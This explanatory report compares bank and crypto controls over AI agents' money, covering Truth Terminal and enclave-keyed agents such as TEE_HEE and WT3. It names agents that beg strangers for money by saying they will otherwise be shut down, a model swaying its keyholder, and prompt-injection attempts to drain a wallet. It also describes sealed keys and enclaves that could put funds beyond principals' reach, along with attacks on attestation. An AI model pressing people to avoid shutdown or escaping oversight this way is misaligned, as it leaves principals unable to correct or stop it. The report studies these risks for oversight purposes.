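# AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets and payment protocols: money outside the bank accounts their principals control

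## What power does a bank account give over an agent's money, and what changes with crypto?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools, for example to send web requests or payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it is supposed to act for. Until recently, an agent that had to pay for something usually needed a person to log in to a bank or type in a card number. Developers have since connected agents directly to bank accounts and cards, and have also given them wallets for cryptocurrency ("crypto"). Crypto is digital money whose transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers rather than by a bank.

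The difference matters because principals limit what an agent can do partly by controlling its money. An agent that cannot pay cannot rent a server or hire anybody. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that once an agent has authority to spend, an error, a misaligned goal or an attacker's manipulation can directly cause a loss of money.

### An agent that pays from a company's bank account

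A small company can have an agent buy data and pay the suppliers from the company's bank account. In April 2026 Meow, a San Francisco financial technology firm, opened its business accounts to agents that run on Claude, ChatGPT and other models. The firm's announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), lists the controls. The company decides whether the agent may send wires and whether it may use ACH, the network for routine transfers between US bank accounts. It also caps each payment and each day's total. By default the agent can only request a payment, which a person then approves, for instance by text message. But a business that makes many payments can raise the thresholds and reduce the number of approval steps, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026).

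Meow's platform also enforces the spending limits itself instead of relying on the agent to follow them. Mercury, another provider of business accounts, takes the same approach with its cards for agents. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, only a person using the firm's app can create a card or change its limit. So an agent that misreads its instructions, or follows a malicious instruction planted in a web page, still can't exceed the limit.

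The bank's own power starts earlier, when it checks who the customer is. Financial firms call this duty "know your customer", or KYC. The US rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR (the online federal code), requires a bank to obtain a name, an address and an identification number before opening an account. For a US customer, that number is a taxpayer number. The bank must then verify the customer's identity, and for a company it may use documents such as articles of incorporation or a business licence. If those leave doubt about a company it considers risky, the bank checks the individuals who have authority over the account. It needs procedures for refusing or closing an account when it cannot form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, and it must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. In the example, the customer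 is the company. The agent may fill in the forms, as Meow's customers can have it do, but it enters the company's taxpayer number and street address.

A bank can also refuse to let an agent move money while still serving the customer. In October 2026, four of the biggest US banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that smaller banks have been more welcoming. Banks have a practical reason for caution. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders told a conference banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

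If something goes wrong later, the bank may lawfully close the account without prior notice in some circumstances, including fraud, according to *The bank closed my checking account and did not notify me* from the OCC, which regulates US national banks. The bank may also generally freeze a suspect transaction, according to the OCC's *I deposited checks/money orders that were fraudulent or did not clear*. A creditor who has won a lawsuit can ask the court to order the bank to freeze the debtor's account, and the tax authorities can seize money without suing first, according to Nolo's *Why Is My Bank Account Frozen?* New York's commercial code also lets a court block a transfer at several points. The court can bar the payer from ordering it, the payer's bank from carrying it out, the recipient's bank from releasing the money, or the recipient from withdrawing it, according to the New York State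 Senate's *Injunction or Restraining Order With Respect to Funds Transfer* (2014).

A payer can undo a bank payment only in limited circumstances. Under the same code, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025) lets a payer cancel an order if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting it. After that, the payer needs the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, the payer can cancel only if nobody authorised the payment or if the payer made one of the listed mistakes: paying twice, paying the wrong party, or paying too much. ACH, whose rules Nacha writes, has a similar list. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* adds certain wrong dates and requires the reversal to reach the other bank within five banking days of settlement. These categories don't cover a purchase that the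 agent made within its limits and the company later regrets.

Banks can do more when they suspect fraud. The sending bank can stop processing an ACH payment, or ask the receiving bank to return or freeze the money, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*. The receiving bank can delay the funds or send them back without waiting for a fraud claim, Payments Dive (2026) reports. But it doesn't have to return them when asked; Nacha's rules only require it to answer the sending bank within ten banking days. Payments over the two US instant networks are final and irrevocable, Visions Federal Credit Union warns customers in *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*. A bank account therefore gives the most control over money that hasn't left it.

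### Keys, wallets and the ledger

A bank account is an entry in the bank's own records, so it exists only if the bank agrees to create it. A crypto account begins with a private key. On the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains, this is a whole number *k* that wallet software picks at random from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. The software multiplies a publicly known point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k* to get the public key, *K = kG*. This takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has found a practical way to recover *k* from *K* with today's computers. The software then converts the public key into an address, the string to which other people send money.

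All of this can happen on a laptop with no internet connection. No registry assigns the numbers, and the range is so large that two people will in practice never pick the same one, so creating a key requires nobody's permission. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of crypto most directly relevant to AI.

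To pay, the agent's software writes a short message stating the amount and the sending and receiving addresses, signs it with the private key, and sends it to the network. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the amount has been changed. Computers on the network check the signature and whether the address has enough money, and one of them adds the payment to the next block of entries. The payment settles once the network has agreed on that block. According to Allen and colleagues, "owning" a bitcoin only means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the ledger.

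The check covers only the signature, so a payment signed by the agent looks exactly like one signed by the company's treasurer, or by a thief, with the same key. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares a private key to a password but adds that nobody can change or replace it. A customer who forgets a bank password can call the bank, but if a key is lost without a backup, the money stays at its address for good.

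Each transaction also has a fee, some or all of which goes to the computers that process it. The sender normally pays it in the blockchain's own currency, which is ether on Ethereum. An agent with $100 in another token but no ether can't send that token unless it gets a little ether or someone else submits the transaction and pays the fee.

A crypto wallet stores keys rather than coins, and control of the money depends on who holds those keys. With a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange holds the keys and signs transactions on the customer's instructions. It can refuse to sign, which gives it roughly the power a bank has, and the customer can lose access if the company fails or is hacked. With a self-custodied wallet, which regulators call "unhosted", the holder has the private key and no company is involved. Payments between two unhosted wallets involve no regulated intermediary,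 according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

When an agent uses a self-custody wallet, the company's control over the money depends on who can use the key. If the company keeps a copy of the agent's key, both can sign transactions, and whichever moves the money first gets it. If only the agent's software can use the key, the company can see the balance on the public ledger but can't move the money.

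Money can also be held in a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out by its own rules. Anyone can send the program a request, and if the conditions in its code are met, it pays without further approval. According to Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, in most cases nobody can change the code once it is on the blockchain, not even its author. This makes a contract useful between parties who do not trust each other, but it also means that mistakes in the code usually cannot be corrected.

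Stablecoins are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The company Circle issues USDC and Tether issues USDT, and smart contracts record who holds how many. The FATF counted over 250 stablecoins by mid-2025, with a total value above $300 billion. They are far more convenient than bitcoin or ether for an agent that has to compare prices or keep to a budget, because the value of bitcoin and ether can swing within a day. But stablecoins also give a company some power over the agent's money again, since Circle and Tether can freeze their tokens at a given address.

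People exchange ordinary money for crypto through services called on-ramps, and exchange crypto back through off-ramps. Most of these services are exchanges, and regulators have concentrated their identity checks there. An agent that earns stablecoins and spends them with sellers who accept them may not need either kind of service.

### One $100 payment, made both ways

Suppose the company's agent owes a data supplier $100. It could pay by ACH from the company's bank account, or send 100 USDC on Ethereum from a self-custodied wallet to the supplier's self-custodied wallet.

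| Step | By bank | By self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The bank can refuse a company it cannot identify. | Nobody can refuse. The software generates a key. |
| Funding | The bank can reject or hold a deposit. | An on-ramp can refuse to sell the USDC. If a customer pays the agent in USDC, no ramp is involved. |
| Ordering the payment | The company's approver can decline it, and the platform blocks anything above the cap. | Only someone who controls the software or the key can stop the signing, unless the company has built a limit around the key. |
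| Processing | The company can cancel until its bank accepts the order. The bank can stop a suspect payment, and a court can restrain the bank. | One computer on the network can leave the payment out, but another can include it. The transfer fails if Circle has frozen either address. |
| Arrival | The supplier's bank can delay or return suspect funds, and a court can bar their release. | No one holds the money for review. |
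| Undoing | The company can reverse listed errors within five banking days. Otherwise it depends on the other side's agreement. | Only the supplier can undo it, by sending 100 USDC back. |
| Spending the proceeds | The supplier's bank can freeze the account. | Circle can freeze the tokens, and an off-ramp can refuse to exchange them. |

Circle and the ramps keep some power over this payment, so Marino and Juels's argument that a blockchain rules out the bank's controls by design is too strong here. They themselves name stablecoin issuers, ramps and custodial wallets as places where control survives. But unlike with a bank transfer, no institution receives the payer's instruction and decides whether to carry it out. If the agent had paid in ether, no issuer would have had power over the payment either.

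An agent does not need crypto to pay without a person's approval. Allen and colleagues stress that software can automate payments through centralised finance too, and a company that loosens its settings at a firm like Meow gets much of the same convenience. If the company later wants to stop the agent's payments, it can call the bank, which can block the account whether or not the agent cooperates. With a self-custodied wallet, the company has to get to the key, or to the machine that uses it, before the agent signs again.

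## Did the AI account Truth Terminal control its memecoin fortune?

Truth Terminal could not spend from its crypto wallet when it became famous. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet, and people made every known decision about what to do with the money. Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, is an account on the social network X whose posts are written by an AI model. In October 2024 strangers sent it tokens that were soon worth over a million dollars on paper, and it became known as the first AI millionaire. Marino and Juels cite it as the most famous real-world example of an AI agent with crypto.

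### The bot and its first $50,000

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. In March 2024 he launched a website called the Infinite Backrooms, on which two copies of Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, talked to each other endlessly. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the events from posts on X, he told the models to explore their dreams and said he would step in if things became dangerous, but he never did. Some of the conversations produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture that has circulated online for years. Ayrey then wrote a paper about this "Goatse Gospel" with help from another copy of Claude.

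He fine-tuned a version of Llama, a model that anyone can download, by training it further on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. The result, Truth Terminal, began posting on X on 17 June 2024.

The bot didn't mention goatse for three weeks, then brought it up on 8 July after a user's question about "deep shitposts" and kept returning to it. Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about the Goatse Gospel, so it was likely to raise the subject sooner or later. This is a simpler explanation than the one suggested by the *Truth Terminal* reconstruction, which compares the behaviour to that of a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The bot's supposed mission came from texts that Ayrey had selected.

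That same month Ayrey posted a picture of the bot's plans for $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, saw it and started a public conversation with the bot. Its plans included a film about the "Goatse Singularity" and a cryptocurrency of its own. Andreessen offered a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin and asked for an address.

Truth Terminal posted a wallet address with an extra word at the end. According to Moneycessity's *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*, Ayrey supplied the correct address and admitted that he had "to help the little guy trim the word 'reflections'". The reconstruction reports that the money went to Ayrey's own crypto wallet.

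### An anonymous token and an endorsement

A memecoin is a token that has no business behind it and whose price depends on attention. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that sites such as pump.fun let anonymous users create a memecoin and offer it for trading.

At 10:11 pm on 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. Just over an hour later, an X user pointed it to a new token with that name, GOAT, which somebody had launched through pump.fun on the Solana blockchain. At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy some. Twelve minutes later, it said it endorsed the token.

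Nobody has publicly identified the token's creator. Lazar (2024) notes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that Ayrey had hinted in August at doing something similar. The Daily Dot described the creators as "supposedly unaffiliated" with him. Ayrey called GOAT a community meme that had grown up around his work.

Accounts also differ on how spontaneous the endorsement was. The Information reported that the bot promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey, which seems to conflict with the question he asked at 1:16 am. Unchained also quotes him telling the bot that it had "goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin", "degens" being slang for reckless crypto traders. Squiffs reported in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that people who had bought GOAT also coaxed the bot into discussing it, to draw more attention to their investment.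 CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) gives the same account. Given the bot's training, it isn't surprising that it said yes when people kept asking about a goatse token.

One user then invited the bot to post a Solana address so that he could send it some GOAT. The bot replied with an address, which soon held about 1.93 million tokens. Other holders sent tokens as thanks. Anyone who knows a Solana address can send tokens to it without the recipient's consent, so the balance grew through other people's transfers, and the bot's part was to post the address.

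### What was the fortune worth?

Headlines about GOAT often gave its market value, the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence. About a billion GOAT existed, and Truth Terminal had roughly 0.2% of them, so the bot's fortune was about one five-hundredth of the number in the headlines.

The Daily Dot and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* both gave figures for the whole wallet in the week after the endorsement. For later dates, Lazar gives the price of a token, and the other sums are calculated from that price.

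| Date in October 2024 | GOAT's market value | Value of the bot's holding |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday of the following week | over $250 million | just under $500,000 (whole wallet) |
| The same week | just under $300 million | over $500,000 (whole wallet) |
| 20 October, at $0.52 a token | about $520 million | about $1 million (GOAT only) |
| 25 October, at about $0.70 a token | about $700 million | about $1.35 million (GOAT only) |

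The bot became a millionaire without making a trade, because the price of GOAT rose. It held the same 1.93 million GOAT on 20 October and 25 October. By 23 January 2025 the price had fallen to about $0.32, so those tokens were worth roughly $610,000.

It may not have been possible to sell the tokens at these prices. Much GOAT trading took place in liquidity pools, which are smart contracts that hold two tokens and let anyone swap one for the other. When GOAT's market value was $268 million, its two main pools held a total of about $5.6 million, according to Unchained. In the usual design, half of that is GOAT itself, which leaves about $2.8 million in SOL, Solana's own currency, to pay sellers.

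Such a pool sets its price by keeping the product of its two balances constant. If it holds *x* GOAT and *y* dollars' worth of SOL, selling *a* GOAT brings in *ya*/(*x* + *a*) dollars before fees. At $0.268 a token, *x* was about 10.4 million. Treating the two pools as one, a sale of all 1.93 million GOAT would have raised about $437,000, against a paper value of $517,000, and lowered the price in the pools by nearly 30%.

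So most of the bot's GOAT was worth close to its paper value, provided other holders did not sell at the same time. There were plenty of buyers, with traders exchanging $120 million of GOAT in a single day. By 25 October, Lazar thought the bot could probably sell a good part of its holding without moving the price. But without new buyers, all the holders together could have taken no more than $2.8 million out of those two pools, whatever GOAT's total market value.

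The largest sum came from another joke token, Fartcoin. According to Rabbit's *What Is Fartcoin?* (2026), the idea came from a conversation in the Infinite Backrooms, and someone launched the token on pump.fun as well. Truth Terminal's holding rose in value from $40,000 to $25 million, according to CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings*. That was nearly 3% of all Fartcoin, a far larger share than the bot had of GOAT, and much harder to sell without lowering the price. Rabbit reports that Fartcoin later fell 92% from its peak of $2.48. At that price, the same tokens would have been worth under $6 million.

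### Who chose the posts and who had the keys?

Squiffs described Truth Terminal as an X profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) also called it autonomous and said it generated its content independently. Ayrey said the bot wrote its posts without his intervention, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*.

Other accounts, including one by Ayrey himself, give him a larger part. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them. Lazar understood that the bot could post freely, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey said he selected among branches of the model's output and steered towards the novel ones.

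These statements are consistent if the model wrote every word and Ayrey chose which ones the public saw. That choice would still give him a lot of influence, because a language model can produce many different replies to the same message, and a person who picks the funniest one shapes the account's character without writing anything.

The bot had even less to do with payments. The software that connected the model to X showed it a simulated computer terminal, where it could type a command to publish a post. A model can act only through the tools connected to it, and Ayrey had not connected one for payments. He wrote on 21 October 2024 that there was "a strong pull" towards letting the bot transact on the blockchain, but he found this the least interesting part of the project.

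He also wrote that the wallet was "managed by me" and that he would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs. He said he would leave the bot's tokens alone until that entity had a transparent way of making decisions.

Some people still tried to get the money through prompt injection, sending the bot messages meant to trick it into transferring its funds. Lazar called these attempts pointless because the bot "can only act through Ayrey". If Ayrey had given the model a tool that signed payments, a well-written message might have emptied the wallet. Lazar also noted that agents seem more vulnerable to such attacks than the language models they are built on.

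Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet gives an agent automation, the ability to transact without a person approving each step, but not independence from the people who can shut it down. Truth Terminal lacked even that automation, and Ayrey held the keys to its self-custodied wallet.

In late October 2024 a hacker took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote a different token. The hacker could post as Ayrey but could not move the bot's funds without the private key. By January 2025 the project had announced a "treasury migration", which worried investors, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). Again, Ayrey or somebody he had trusted with the key had to move the tokens.

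### The Truth Collective and the Fartcoin sale

In January 2025 Ayrey announced that he had set up the legal entity he had promised, a non-profit foundation called the Truth Collective, to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. The foundation was meant to protect Truth Terminal from outside interference and help it achieve its current objectives, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). It had enough money to hire a team, award grants and buy computing hardware. Ayrey had also gathered a council of people he called highly ethical to act as the bot's agents and advocates and as a source of training data.

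Ayrey described the arrangement as a short-term guardianship or conservatorship. In a conservatorship, one person manages the affairs of another who cannot manage them alone, so the comparison implies that people were making the decisions. The long-term goal was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Ayrey could not do this just by deciding to, since, as Lazar points out, the law generally treats an agent as software operated by whoever deploys it. When Ayrey wrote of giving the bot legal authority over its wallet, Lazar doubted that the US tax authorities would be persuaded.

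The first big transaction shows how the guardianship worked. At the beginning of January, Ayrey and the project's finance committee discussed what to do with the wallet without disturbing the market. An anonymous buyer offered to buy some of the Fartcoin "over the counter", in a private deal instead of through a public pool. Ayrey and the committee accepted on the condition that the buyer would not resell in a way that hurt the price, and completed the sale around midday on 21 January. They spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT, which they planned to hold long term.

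Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, put the sale at $25 million and attributed it to a "suspected human operator", though Ayrey had described the sale himself. Despite the sale's careful terms, Fartcoin fell 13% in a day by Amaral's figures and over 16% by CoinGape's, while GOAT gained 16%.

Ayrey had a personal interest in that gain. He had disclosed in October that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all received as gifts, and had promised not to trade on his inside knowledge. If he still had all of them in January, a 16% rise added about $54,000 to their value. He also promised to donate his GOAT to Truth Terminal eventually, which would remove the conflict of interest. A principal who manages money in an agent's name can benefit from how that money is invested, and the agent cannot effectively object.

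### A human-held fund, or money raised by an AI's words?

On one reading, Truth Terminal was a mascot. Ayrey chose its training texts, its tools and at least some of its posts. An unknown person created the GOAT token, traders bid up its price, and people then held and invested the money. The bot's supposed independence helped sell the token. Blockworks observed that buyers could justify choosing GOAT over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had spent months preparing the ground for it. When somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts, the price plunged. Everyone who owned GOAT therefore had a reason to exaggerate how much the bot did alone, so early descriptions of it as fully autonomous deserve some suspicion.

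This reading is right about control but explains less about where the money came from. A company can limit its agent by giving it less money, but nobody had set such a budget for Truth Terminal. Andreessen made his grant after a conversation with the bot, and strangers sent it GOAT because of its posts. On 21 October it briefly endorsed another token, $Russell, and the price rose 30% within hours, according to the *Truth Terminal* reconstruction. The bot needed an audience for all of this, but not access to a wallet.

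Ayrey, who was supposed to be in charge, told CIP that the model's humour and "stickiness" had persuaded him too, leading him to take actions on its behalf. Lazar calls him the agent's agent. If a model can persuade the person who holds the keys, that person's control protects against thieves and mistakes better than against the model's influence.

There is little evidence for the reconstruction's further claim that the episode was market manipulation that followed from the bot's pursuit of its goals. The bot told Andreessen in July that it wanted to launch a cryptocurrency, but over the next three months it posted about such a plan only once, for a token called $TRUTH. Someone else then launched GOAT, and the traders who pressed the bot to endorse it had a clearer financial plan than the bot did.

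It is also hard to know how much of the money came from the bot's words and how much from the story around them. Andreessen has a large following, and his attention alone could have made the account famous. People have launched successful memecoins around ordinary jokes, with no AI involved. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* connects the episode to people's tendency to see language models as somebody rather than something, which would make an AI's appeal for money more effective than its wording alone would explain. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "reasons like a toddler" and that many people were making money from what was basically a baby.

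A bot may not need to reason well to attract donations, and other bots have since sought them without a famous patron. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that asked people for $20 and said they would be shut down without it. Refusing to fund an agent is a weaker safeguard if strangers will fund it instead.

The Truth Collective ties that kind of money more lastingly to the bot's wishes. Ayrey set it up to help Truth Terminal achieve its objectives, so the foundation's council has a reason to pay for things he might not have chosen himself. But the council can still refuse. If the bot asked again for its film about the Goatse Singularity, it would have to persuade the council, because it could not sign a payment to the film crew.

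## Can an AI agent hold a key that no human has?

A program can create a private key that no person ever sees, and in October 2024 developers used this method to give an AI agent its own wallet. They presented the agent, TEE_HEE, as an answer to bots like Truth Terminal, whose developer held the keys. But the people who host such an agent, update its code or run its AI model can still stop or influence its payments.

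### Five ways to hold an agent's key

Most agents have a simpler arrangement in which a person or group controls the money, according to *The Future of Crypto x AI*, a promotional article from the blockchain project Oasis.

| Arrangement | Who can spend? | Who can stop spending? | Who can recover the funds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person holds the key and the agent proposes payments | The person | The person, by not signing | The person, or anyone with a backup of the key |
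| A company holds the key and the agent has an access token | The company, normally at the agent's request | The company, or the principal by cancelling the token | The principal, if the company is solvent and cooperates |
| The agent's server stores the key | The agent's software, and anyone who can copy the key from the server | Whoever runs the server, unless somebody has already copied the key | Anyone with a copy of the key |
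| Several signers hold shares of the key | Any group of signers that meets the threshold | Enough signers to leave the others below the threshold | Any group that meets the threshold |
| A program creates the key inside a secure enclave and never releases it | Only the program in the enclave | Whoever runs the machine, by switching it off | Nobody, unless the program includes a recovery route |

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services such as Turnkey, which exist because developers cannot assume that the computer running an agent is a safe place for a key. If an intruder copies a key from the agent's server, switching the server off no longer protects the money. Such a service keeps the key elsewhere and signs payments for the agent, which sends an access token with each request. The service can cancel the token, and it can check each payment against the principal's rules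 before signing.

Splitting the key among several parties avoids relying on a single machine or person. *CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which *N* parties each hold a share of the key. Any *m* of them can sign together, while fewer than *m* shares reveal nothing about the key. With three shares and a threshold of two, any two parties can make or block a payment, and the money can still be spent if one share is lost.

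### What an enclave seals and what outsiders can check

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is a hardware-protected part of a computer meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. Phones already use enclaves to protect keys and fingerprint checks, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Allen and colleagues note that blockchains do not keep data confidential by default, so anyone could read a key stored in an ordinary smart contract.

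Outsiders cannot see inside the enclave, but they can check which program is running there through a procedure called remote attestation. As *πCreds* (2026) explains, the manufacturer embeds a signing key in the chip. When the program loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then signs a certificate containing this hash and data from the program, such as the public key of a new wallet.

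The outsider checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, then compares the hash with one calculated from the published program. If the hashes match, the outsider can read the program's source code to see what it does with the private key. If the program generates the key itself and has no way to release it, nobody else should have a copy.

This reasoning fails if a person created the key and then loaded it into the enclave. That person may have kept a copy, and no later certificate can rule it out.

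### TEE_HEE's week of independence

Nous Research, an AI company, built TEE_HEE with Teleport, a project of the crypto company Flashbots. They wanted to solve what they called the "mechanical turk problem", after the 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. The developer of an ordinary bot has its passwords and keys, so the public cannot tell whether the AI or the developer is acting.

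TEE_HEE had an X account and an Ethereum wallet. The wallet was easier because the program in the enclave could generate a private key and keep it. The X account had belonged to the developers, so the program changed the passwords for it and the linked email account, then removed the other ways of logging in. It immediately produced a certificate that included the account's name, and then posted every 30 minutes.

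The agent held the wallet key only in the sense that the software around its AI model did; the model itself never had it. That software ran inside the enclave, which also contained the agent's stored memories and credentials, but it sent requests to a model outside through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The developers made sure that those requests never included the private key.

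The developers also set the program to reveal the account credentials to them after seven days, so that they could take the account back or pass it to another AI. Nous Research describes this release only for account credentials and says the wallet's private key never leaves the enclave. If that description is literally accurate, the developers could recover the X account but not any ether in the wallet.

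TEE_HEE went live on 29 October 2024, according to a timeline in Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, so the credentials were due on 5 November. The repository record for Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024) shows that the developers were still updating the public code two days later. There seems to be no published account of whether they took the X account back or what happened to the wallet.

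### What the certificate left open

Even at launch, outsiders had to do more than compare two hashes. Phala, which supplied software for the enclave, said nobody could yet rebuild the underlying operating system exactly from its source code, though people could inspect the finished version. The developers also could not publish a settings file because it contained secrets, including access keys for outside services. Phala used a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about data without revealing the data, to show that the file pointed to the right program.

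An attestation certificate identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. A program that sends all its money to its developer on a set date would get just as valid a certificate as one that never does. TEE_HEE's seven-day release was part of the program running in the enclave, so people could have found it by reading the code, but not by checking the signature alone.

A memecoin called $TEE appeared 34 minutes after the developers announced the bot, and its paper value reached $45 million. Phala said that neither the bot nor its developers were involved with the token, and that the attestation made this easy to verify for the bot. People could check whether the bot's code created tokens, but the attestation could not show whether a developer had created $TEE on their own laptop.

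### WT3, a trading agent that serves its maker's token

Oasis, which runs a blockchain based on enclaves, later used a similar design for a trading agent called WT3. According to Oasis' *Introducing WT3*, the agent generates and controls its keys inside an enclave and trades on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid and other platforms. Oasis is promoting its own product, so its claims about WT3's independence need outside confirmation. The Oasis Protocol Foundation said it would give WT3 $100,000 to start with.

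Part of WT3's returns is meant to be spent on buying and destroying ROSE, Oasis's own token. This leaves fewer tokens, which should help the price for everyone who still holds ROSE. Oasis can therefore benefit from WT3's money without having WT3's key, because the developers decided in advance where part of the profit would go.

Unlike TEE_HEE, which relies on one machine to keep its key, WT3 relies on several computers on Oasis's network to manage its key together, according to Oasis's *Decentralized Key Management*. The wallet should therefore survive the loss of any one of those computers.

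WT3 also keeps its trading strategy confidential, so investors can use attestation to check that nobody has changed the strategy, but not to judge whether it is any good. Oasis itself advises people not to trust an agent unless it is open source and someone has audited it.

### Why a key no longer identifies who controls the money

People who trace crypto usually assume that one person or organisation controls each address. This used to be sensible, because anyone who shared a private key risked losing everything to the other holder. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet that removes this risk. It keeps the key on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs inside enclaves, and uses a program to decide who may obtain a signature, for which payment and until when. They call such a key "encumbered".

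In one example, a wallet contains 15 ether. Alice may spend 5 of them over the next week, and Bob may spend the other 10. When either asks for a signature, the program checks that the amount requested plus the amount that person has already spent does not exceed their allowance. If Alice has spent 3 ether, she can get a signature for 2 more, but not for 3. The wallet can also let her transfer her allowance to somebody else without moving any ether, so the public ledger shows no change.

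Alice could equally be an AI agent, and Bob the company that launched it. The ledger would show one address with 15 ether, and every payment would carry the same kind of signature. If the company advertised the wallet as the agent's own, donors could not tell from the ledger that the company could spend two-thirds of it. Conversely, a person could rent an address with a good reputation to an agent. Austgen and colleagues also warn of faked thefts, in which the owner sends money to a supposed thief's address but secretly keeps the power to spend it.

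The useful question is who can obtain a signature. In the prototype, whoever first requests a key becomes its "access manager" and grants the rights to use it. The access manager never sees the key and cannot withdraw a right before it expires. A smart contract can also be the access manager, in which case its code determines who gets these rights.

Under a planned fallback, backup enclaves would release each key to its access manager if Sapphire failed to sign for a set period, such as a week. This would protect users from losing their money in an outage, but it could also give a person a key that no human had held before.

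Austgen and colleagues also describe a defence for applications that need to know that a person controls an address. The application can demand a "proof of complete knowledge", which shows that someone has had unrestricted access to the private key. Such a proof would also reveal if a claim like TEE_HEE's were false. Once a person has seen a key, nobody can ever prove that an enclave alone has it. A developer who wants to hand an existing wallet to an agent therefore has to create a new key inside the enclave and move the money to the new key's address.

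### Who can still intervene?

TEE_HEE ran on a single machine, and its developers acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug". More elaborate cryptography does not prevent this. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent for a test version of the Solana blockchain and derived the numbers in its neural network from the agent's private key. The blockchain rejected any attempt to substitute a different neural network. But Suzuki says that whoever hosts such an agent on one machine can still halt or seize it. The host had to resume this agent twice during a run of about two and a half days.

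Other papers describe the technology as more advanced. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls agents with sealed keys "sovereign". *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun as a live case in which no human can step in when agents in enclaves launch tokens and create successors. That claim is hard to reconcile with an interview in *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025). A developer said the team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun, which makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks.

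A bank can block an account and later return the money, but a principal who permanently shuts down the only enclave that has a key loses the money along with the agent. Someone who has put $100,000 into an agent's wallet may hesitate to do that over a $500 mistake.

Updates give people a subtler kind of control. A new version of the program has a different hash, so somebody has to decide whether it may use the old key. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that one person with a key, a group of signers or a vote by an online organisation could decide this. Whoever has that authority could approve a version that sends them the money. If no updates are allowed, nobody can fix a bug, and a change at an outside service the agent needs could leave its funds stuck.

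Attackers can also break the enclave itself. In 2025 researchers published two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, when current enclaves write the same data to the same memory address, the encrypted result is always the same. An attacker who installs a small device between the memory and its socket can exploit this to extract secrets, and a full fix requires new hardware. Phala's assurance that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with TEE_HEE therefore looks far too strong.

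A thief who steals a wallet key can spend the money in that wallet. Stealing an attestation key lets an attacker forge certificates, so that a program on an ordinary computer can pass as sealed while its owner reads every secret. *πCreds* concludes that such a theft completely invalidates attestation's guarantees.

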